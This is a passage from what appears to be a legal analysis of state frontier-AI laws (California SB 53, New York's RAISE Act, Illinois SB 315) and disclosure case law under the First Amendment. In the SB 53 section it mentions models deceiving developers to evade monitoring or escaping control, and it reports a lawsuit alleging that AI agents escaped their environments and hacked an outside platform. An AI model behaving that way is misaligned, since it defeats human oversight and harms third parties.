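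SB 1047 would have some chance of surviving strict scrutiny. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, and the bill was limited to catastrophic harm, careless developers and information that people could not readily get elsewhere. Salib thinks a law confined to the most dangerous outputs might survive. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court also accepted a preventive law without proof that the plaintiffs' own teaching would lead to violence. The developer would reply that the state could punish attackers, or require closer monitoring of suspicious users, without making companies suppress answers to everyone else.

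A narrow law is hard to make effective because developers can't control outputs precisely. Salib expects that a rule strong enough to prevent the worst answers would need a buffer zone, with penalties for help with lesser dangers such as tear gas or rat poison. The wider the buffer, the more easily a developer could show that the law suppresses more speech than necessary.

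## SB 53: from safety mandates to published safety frameworks

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law", which arguably understates the difference. SB 53 mainly requires developers to write about catastrophic risk and to publish part of what they write. It doesn't forbid them to train or release a model, and it creates no liability for a model's answers.

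Most of the speech arguments against SB 1047 therefore don't apply to SB 53, but the public record doesn't show that the drafters intended this. Wiener, the legislative committees and the governor presented the law as a response to the veto and to industry's concerns. The committee analyses of the disclosure duties don't mention free speech, and neither do the opponents' letters printed in them.

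### Who must comply, and with what

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Any later fine-tuning by the developer counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 drops SB 1047's test based on the cost of computing power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

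| Duty | Who | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Publication, and conduct that matches it |
| Basic transparency report at release | All frontier developers | Publication |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments at release | Large developers | Publication |
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Confidential report to the state |
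| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Confidential report to the state |
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | A limit on what the company may say |
| No such statements about following its own framework | Large developers | A limit on what the company may say |
| No gagging of or retaliation against whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Conduct, and a notice to employees |
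| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large developers | Conduct |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

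- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

The weapons clause in SB 53, like the one in SB 1047, is about the information a model gives its users. SB 1047 could have made a developer liable for a dangerous answer, while SB 53 requires large developers to assess and write about the chance of such an answer.

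SB 53's exclusion for public information is stricter than SB 1047's, but it matters less because SB 53 creates no claim against a developer over a model's answer. The exclusion lets a developer leave out of its assessments the danger that its model will repeat what is in a textbook. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

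### The published framework

A frontier AI framework is a document describing how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release.

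The law does not prescribe what the company says on any of these topics, whereas California wrote the notice it required pregnancy clinics to provide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, said the bill set no specific standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with such risks. On that reading, a company that never hires outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

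A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said companies would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model that passes a certain bioweapons threshold until outside testers have checked the safeguards. If the company releases such a model early, it breaks the law. This is the closest SB 53 comes to a rule against releasing a model. The company writes the rule and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is harder to violate, so the duty to comply gives developers some reason to promise little. The California Chamber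 of Commerce warned in July of a related problem, that a developer might be stuck with a safeguard described in its protocol even after finding a better one.

### The report at release

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A developer that already puts this information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, doesn't need to write a separate report.

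A compelled-speech challenge would probably focus on the additional summaries rather than on plainly factual disclosures such as a release date, because assessing whether a model could help someone kill 50 people involves judgment.

Developers may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

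### Reports that stay with the state

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

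The state's public records law does not apply to either kind of report. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, and from 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual anonymized summary. These reports therefore have a small audience, although the state still compels developers to make them.

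SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against AI companies, alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform. Unless the agents' deception met the conditions above, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the episode, because the complaint does not describe anyone being hurt.

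### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

The ban on false statements is the only part of SB 53 that forbids speech. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an executive's interview. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

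The whistleblower rules mostly protect employees' speech by limiting the company's control over them. They cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. It must notify them of these rights, for example with a workplace poster or a yearly letter. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

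A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the disclosure, reporting or false-statement rules, or for each failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it. Employees can sue separately under the whistleblower rules and recover attorney's fees if they win.

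Unlike SB 1047, the disclosure chapter does not expressly let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release. Attorney General Rob Bonta still seems to intend to use the powers he has. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

### How a whistleblower bill became a disclosure law

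For its first six months, SB 53 imposed no disclosure duties on model developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, describes a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

On June 17, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published the report Newsom had commissioned after the veto. Three weeks later, Wiener amended SB 53 to require published safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reports. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the Senate had approved the bill "under its previous language".

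The privacy committee toughened the bill in July, adding yearly independent audits from 2030 and penalties of up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations. Its amendments also required a developer to disclose whether it could shut down the models it controlled.

Then, in early September, the bill became much milder. The committee's September 11 analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), explains that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns". The audits disappeared, and the maximum penalty fell to $1 million. Several other changes would help California in a compelled-speech case:

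- The July text required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail". The final law asks only how they approach each subject.
- A developer no longer had to publish its reasons for releasing a model. The July text had required this for releases that posed a catastrophic risk, and the committee had proposed extending it to all releases.
- Assessments of internal use moved from the company's website to a confidential report.
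- The ban on false statements gained its exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith.
- The definition of catastrophic risk gained the exclusion for public information.

The duty to publish reasons was probably the hardest of these to defend, because it would have made a company publicly justify its own decision, which is much closer to stating an opinion than to reporting a fact.

The Senate accepted the final version 29–8 on September 13, according to LegiScan. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. The committee's explanation is worded more diplomatically but is consistent with that report.

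### The reasons the drafters gave

The leaders of Newsom's working group were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047. In the passages the committee quotes, their report argues that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and that sharing this knowledge would support informed oversight "without stifling innovation". It compares developers to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. None of the quoted passages recommends disclosure as a way to avoid a First Amendment problem.

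The report does not fully explain the law either. Lobbying and negotiation better explain two of the legislature's choices. The report called for independent evaluation of models, which the legislature dropped along with the audits. It also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models, but the final law has a revenue threshold five times as high as the one the committee proposed in July.

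Wiener gave the same history at the September 11 hearing, where he traced the bill to the veto and the working group, according to a CalMatters transcript. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field", referring to promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. Two weeks later, the *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the bill's provisions were based on the working group's report and its principle of "trust but verify". Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

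The two judiciary committees were the most natural places for a constitutional analysis, but both considered the bill before Wiener added the disclosure duties. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2025) for July 1, a week before that change, still lists the bill under "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". That left the privacy committee to review the duties. Its two analyses run to about 80 pages and don't discuss the First Amendment, though they cover bioweapons, tobacco, Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice and the market for AI auditors.

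### What opponents argued

In 2024, Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 an unconstitutional prior restraint. Its letter against SB 53, as the committee printed it in July, contains no First Amendment argument. The group objects that the definition of catastrophic risk is vague, that planning for unlikely misuse would burden startups, and that published reports would expose business strategies and help attackers. It uses the phrase "forced transparency" to make a point about competition and security, not compelled speech. The group seems to have reused some older material, since it attacks a $100 million computing-cost threshold that was in SB 1047 but not in SB 53. This makes the absence of the constitutional argument somewhat more surprising.

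The California Chamber of Commerce, writing with other trade groups, took an "oppose unless amended" position on SB 53. In a July letter, it compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting a plan of its security cameras online. In a September letter, it thanked Wiener for his amendments but still objected to having to justify redactions, to the 15-day deadline, and to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Neither letter, as printed, mentions free speech.

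These letters also suggest where some of the most speech-friendly provisions came from. In July the Chamber asked for a narrower definition of risk that left out "publicly available data" and nonmaterial contributions, and the September amendments added exclusions for both. The exclusion for public information looks like a First Amendment safeguard, but the Chamber's stated reason was that a more focused protocol would be more effective. The Chamber also wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones, but it got the weaker good-faith exemption.

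The legislature's findings might also show whether First Amendment concerns shaped SB 53 without being stated, because a state that expects a challenge has good reason to build a record that the danger is real. That record weakened as the bill advanced. The July text cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the enacted law says only that "there is concern". The final text also dropped a finding about the gap between what companies know and what the public knows. A lawyer preparing to answer *NIFLA* would have wanted to keep both, because California lost that case partly for lack of evidence of harm. On the other hand, the enacted law added a finding that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is needed to give the public accurate information, which fits *Zauderer*'s requirement of factual disclosure rather well. But this is thin evidence of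 a motive, since anyone who thought voluntary reports were inconsistent might have written the same words.

Lawmakers knew that AI bills could face First Amendment objections. The Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025), published on the day of SB 53's July hearing, reported that industry groups were warning of First Amendment violations in other California bills, including one on companion chatbots, and that several bill authors expected hard fights in federal court. Wiener or his lawyers may well have considered *Bernstein* or prior restraint when they chose disclosure, but these documents don't show that they did.

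Later commentary instead links SB 53 to the First Amendment by predicting litigation over disclosure laws. Lawfare lists it among a growing number of AI transparency laws, and Sokhansanj observes that companies could use the arguments in xAI's complaint against AB 2013, the training-data law, to challenge other disclosure requirements. Neither suggests that California chose disclosure to avoid a speech challenge.

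### Where the companies stood

Anthropic endorsed the bill. In a letter that the committee reprinted in September, it praised SB 53 for using disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic said that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed similar practices, but argued that without a law, labs would face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Because Anthropic already publishes its framework, it has an interest in making rivals do the same, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

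*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that OpenAI told Newsom that AI labs should have to comply only with federal standards. It also reports that Andreessen Horowitz suggested in 2025 that some California AI bills might violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the rule against states unfairly limiting trade with other states. That constitutional objection was about interstate commerce, not the First Amendment.

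Trade groups were more hostile to the bill than the labs were. The Business Software Alliance's August 21 letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), opposed it, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. In September, the committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. Swift (2026) reported in July that xAI's case against AB 2013 was the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted AB 2013's required disclosures instead of suing. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits are suing AI companies, and their lawsuit does not contest SB 53.

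Several factors probably explain the lack of a challenge. The largest developers were already publishing much of what the law requires, and the maximum penalty is tiny compared with their revenue. A challenger would also have to explain to a judge and to its customers why it objects to describing how it prevents mass deaths. Any company that does object can wait for the outcome of xAI's appeal.

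## The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, about a month before Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill. That July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the New York bill "would bar model releases that pose certain risks", which made it more like SB 1047 than SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it in December, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. The rewritten version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, has no such bar and copies much of its wording from California.

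### The June 2025 text

Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, sponsored the bill. The text reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It barred them from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying meant making a model available to others or using it, except to train or test models or to comply with the law. The rule therefore covered open-weight releases, paid access and much of a company's internal use.

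Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

The June text of the RAISE Act contained nearly the same rule as SB 1047, and a developer could have challenged it with the same speech arguments. It was more vulnerable to them in one respect, because it did not exclude harm from information that was already publicly available elsewhere. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before anyone was hurt.

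However, the bill dealt more carefully than SB 1047 with harm done by third parties. Harm involving a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer accused of helping an attacker could have contested each of these points without invoking the First Amendment.

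The June version also compelled speech. Before deploying a model, a developer had to publish a safety protocol describing protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". A company that took no precautions could arguably comply with SB 53 by honestly saying so, but it could not have complied with the June version that way.

### How the text changed

New York's governor can negotiate changes, known as chapter amendments, to a bill that has already passed. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that she can also delay deciding on a controversial bill until the end of the year. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19. The Senate passed the agreed amendments on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

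The June version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or around March 19. On paper, New York therefore seems to have banned the release of dangerous models for about a week, until Hochul signed the amendments. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June version and replaces it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

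| Provision | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Release | Barred if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar based on risk |
| Safeguards | Developer must adopt "appropriate safeguards" | Developer must follow its own framework |
| Published documents | Safety protocol | Framework, and a transparency report for each new model |
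| Reportable incidents | Various events that show an increased risk of critical harm, such as theft of weights | Mostly events that cause death or injury |
| False statements | Only knowing ones, in or about required documents | Any that are material and concern catastrophic risk, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded from catastrophic risk |
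| Injunctions | Attorney general may seek them | No such provision |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the bar on deployment. It also says they removed an audit requirement and whistleblower protections, but the text the legislature passed in June contained neither. Cooley was probably comparing the final law with an earlier draft.

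Removing the bar changes what a company would have to argue in court. Against the June version, it could have claimed that New York was stopping it from publishing, but it would first have had to convince a judge that weights or a model's answers are speech. Against the final version, it doesn't have to prove this, because a requirement to write a framework for the public plainly involves speech. But the company can then object only to being made to publish, and courts accept many rules that make businesses disclose facts.

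The final law is milder in most ways, but it regulates more of what companies say. It adds transparency reports and a duty to publish a justification for any material change to a framework. It also widens the ban on false statements, which now covers statements outside the required documents and excuses an honest mistake only if the mistake was reasonable.

### Where New York differs from California

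The final RAISE Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days. A company may get details wrong in a 72-hour report, but it can file an amended one later. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and the required description of the incident is a "short and plain statement", so the rule isn't an obvious target for a speech challenge.

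The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office can write regulations, and the law expressly lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California gave no agency comparable power. The office's regulations could lead to speech disputes that the statute itself does not. For example, if the office required companies to publish accounts of incidents they had reported in confidence, a company that did not object to the RAISE Act might still challenge the regulation.

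New York also requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of ten subjects, while SB 53 requires the developer to describe only how it approaches them. California had removed similar wording from SB 53 in September 2025. The phrase makes it easier for the attorney general to call a framework inadequate, but it also gives companies more reason to claim that the state is dictating what they write.

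The only remaining condition on release is that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and certain owners, including anyone with at least 5 percent of a privately held company. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes.

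The requirement resembles a license in form, since a company needs the statement before it can operate. It is much closer to registering a business, since the law does not provide for the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous or because officials dislike the model's answers. A challenger's best point would be that the office decides what information the statement must contain, which leaves officials some discretion over it.

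The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file the statement. The attorney general must go to court to seek the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these penalties also cover a missing statement. California's limit is $1 million for each violation, including repeat violations.

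### The reasons Hochul and the sponsors gave

When Hochul signed the June version, she objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She described the changes as clarifications and said they would include frameworks "with standardized criteria", according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), but they write that after vigorous negotiations, the amendments she insisted on "dampened considerably" the bill's reach.

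Her complaint about specificity fits the ban on deployment, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, but removing the ban went well beyond clarifying it. Consistency with California's law also had appeal. The *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) from Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". None of these explanations mentions free speech.

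Bores had defended the June version by pointing out that AI companies promised to have safety plans but no law required that these plans exist, "that they be reasonable, or that they are followed in practice". The final law requires large developers to have a plan and follow it, but drops the requirement that the plan be reasonable, which was the part of the bill that most resembled ordinary safety regulation.

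Gounardes sponsored the amendments. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) note that the major developers already publish frameworks, but that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information. They conclude that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary, almost exactly California's wording. The findings explain why New York wanted disclosure, but they don't explain why it gave up the bar.

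In May 2026 Gounardes introduced a bill that would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). The bill was still in committee that month. If it passed, New York would find it harder to argue that each company decides for itself what its framework contains. The state could reply that it was regulating safety precautions, and that the framework merely records them.

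### Objections in New York

The AI Alliance's *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses* attacked the June version on behalf of a coalition of more than 190 organizations. Its argument was economic, although it warned twice of a "chilling effect", a phrase lawyers often use about speech. The Alliance expected companies to stop releasing open models because they might be liable for what other people did with them, and it called the "unreasonable risk" standard subjective.

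The Alliance overstated some of this. It claimed that developers would be liable for other people's actions that they "cannot predict or control", but the bill counted harm caused by a human attacker only if it was foreseeable and preventable. It also claimed that the bill had no exception for research and development, but the definition of deployment excluded training and testing. Its complaint about internal use was more accurate.

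In *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation focused on the attorney general, who it said would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. It cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that generally supports regulation, who had called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear". These criticisms could have supported a First Amendment objection, because the *Bernstein* panel had condemned export licensing largely for giving officials too much discretion, but the Reason Foundation did not make that connection. The comparison would have been imperfect, since New York's attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a risk was unreasonable.

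Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objection was again about interstate commerce. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article on the firm's website, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that bills proposed in New York as well as California raised the problem.

Others treated state AI laws mainly as a threat to industry. The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* warned that "fear-based laws" in the states could undermine a technology still "in its infancy". Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), announced in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores in his race for Congress. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC attacked his bill as bad for American competitiveness, not as censorship.

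### Illinois adds an outside auditor

Illinois's SB 315 apparently began as a placeholder, which Senator Don Harmon filed in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, started amending it in May 2026, and within three weeks it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In a statement in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she argued that the state had a responsibility "to confront the catastrophic risks" of AI systems. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

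The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enrolled, uses California's definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, including the exclusion for publicly available information. It does not bar the release of risky models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until January 1, 2028.

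Because Illinois's requirements take effect on different dates, a large developer releasing a model during 2027 must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. The developer should already have one, because California requires it.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common subjects. The main differences are these:

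| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028, with a published report |
| Disclosure statement needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency with general rulemaking power | No | Yes | No |
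| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit is the most important addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from documents developers write about themselves to independent verification. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

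The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's publication and framework rules, explains any material deviations, recommends improvements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its website.

SB 1047 had a similar audit requirement, and California removed audits from SB 53 before passing it. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states that will make a developer publish an auditor's judgment of it. The developer might disagree with a finding that its internal controls are weak. Such a finding is partly an opinion, and *Zauderer*'s lenient test covers only factual and uncontroversial disclosures. The developer could also argue that Illinois would learn just as much from a confidential report.

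Illinois could reasonably answer that the developer chooses the auditor and can publish a rebuttal beside the report, and that public companies have published auditors' opinions on their accounts for decades. The auditor also checks whether the company follows the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe, which should keep much of the report factual. But financial auditors apply their profession's detailed, settled standards. The Illinois law requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming any, and standards for auditing AI safety are still new.

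SB 315's other additions matter less for speech. Large developers must supply their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. They must share whistleblowers' internal reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. The law also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

Illinois gives federal law a larger role than New York does. New York lets a company satisfy the RAISE Act's incident-reporting rule by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois lets a company comply with all of SB 315 this way, but the state may approve a federal standard only if the standard requires comparable independent audits.

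The known objections in Illinois were practical. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns. Legislators responded by specifying auditors' qualifications, what an audit must include and how developers could protect proprietary information. They also postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue. The article mentions no free-speech objection, and the unanimous House vote suggests that nobody pressed one strongly.

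### No lawsuit against either law

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have challenged the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. Neither law is in force yet, but that would not necessarily prevent a suit. In November, the trade group NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike down a different New York law before it took effect. That law requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings, and NetChoice argues that it forces companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

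A frontier developer could not easily make the same argument, because New York and Illinois choose the subjects a framework must cover but the company writes the text. The published audit in Illinois comes closer to a message the company did not choose, though an auditor hired by the company writes it, not the state.

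## Court rulings on California disclosure laws outside frontier AI

Nobody has challenged SB 53, but businesses have challenged other California disclosure laws for years, and the Ninth Circuit has decided most of those cases. Three of the laws resembled the frontier statutes in that the state chose the subjects and each company wrote its own disclosures. The court blocked the disputed part of all three.

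A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel must follow earlier panels' published rulings unless the Supreme Court or a larger Ninth Circuit panel has overturned them. The newest decision, on climate reporting, therefore had to follow older rulings that are not entirely consistent with each other. Most of the cases reached the court over a preliminary injunction, so the judges were predicting who would win.

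### Berkeley's notice about phones

In 2015 the city of Berkeley ordered phone shops to display or hand out a notice it had written. According to the notice, people who carried a connected phone in a pocket or bra might exceed federal guidelines for exposure to radio-frequency radiation. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked for an injunction and lost. The Supreme Court told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*, the pregnancy-center case, and the Ninth Circuit again ruled for the city, 2–1, in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019).

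The court applied the lenient *Zauderer* test and interpreted it broadly. It held that a government may require a factual disclosure for reasons other than correcting misleading advertising, such as protecting health. It also held that a true statement is not controversial merely because it touches on a controversial subject. In the court's reading of *NIFLA*, the abortion notice failed because it made clinics take a side in a heated political dispute, against their mission.

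The Ninth Circuit majority allowed Berkeley's phone notice because it found every sentence in it true. Federal regulators already required manufacturers to give buyers similar information, and shops could add their own comments to the notice. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented because she thought the notice as a whole would lead customers to conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. In 2020 a trial judge held that federal law preempted the ordinance, but the Ninth Circuit's reading of *Zauderer* is still binding.

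### Cancer warnings for food and weedkiller

Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer. The rulings that help challengers most concern warnings about two of those chemicals.

Acrylamide forms when people bake, fry or roast starchy food, so it is in bread, chips and coffee. The standard Proposition 65 warning said acrylamide was "known" to the state to cause cancer, which was true in the narrow sense that the state had put it on the law's list. But scientists disagreed about whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in humans, and the Ninth Circuit thought shoppers would take "known" to mean that the question was settled. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), it held that the warning probably failed the *Zauderer* test,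 and it upheld an injunction against new lawsuits over missing warnings. The court also considered that private citizens can sue to enforce Proposition 65, so a company that chose milder wording risked having to defend it in court. A trial judge made the injunction permanent in 2025.

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as probably carcinogenic in 2015, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and most other regulators found that it probably was not. California proposed several versions of the warning, the last of which included both the international classification and the EPA's disagreement with it.

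The Ninth Circuit rejected even the newest wording of California's glyphosate warning in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). It applied the *Central Hudson* test because it found the message controversial. The majority accepted that public health was a substantial interest, but did not think California could advance it by making sellers spread a disputed claim they believed to be false. It reasoned that the state could publish its own views on glyphosate instead. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented and would have let the trial judge consider the newest wording first.

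### Reports on content moderation and on risks to children

In the summer of 2024, the same three judges, Milan Smith, Mark Bennett and Anthony Johnstone, ruled on two disclosure laws that did not prescribe any wording.

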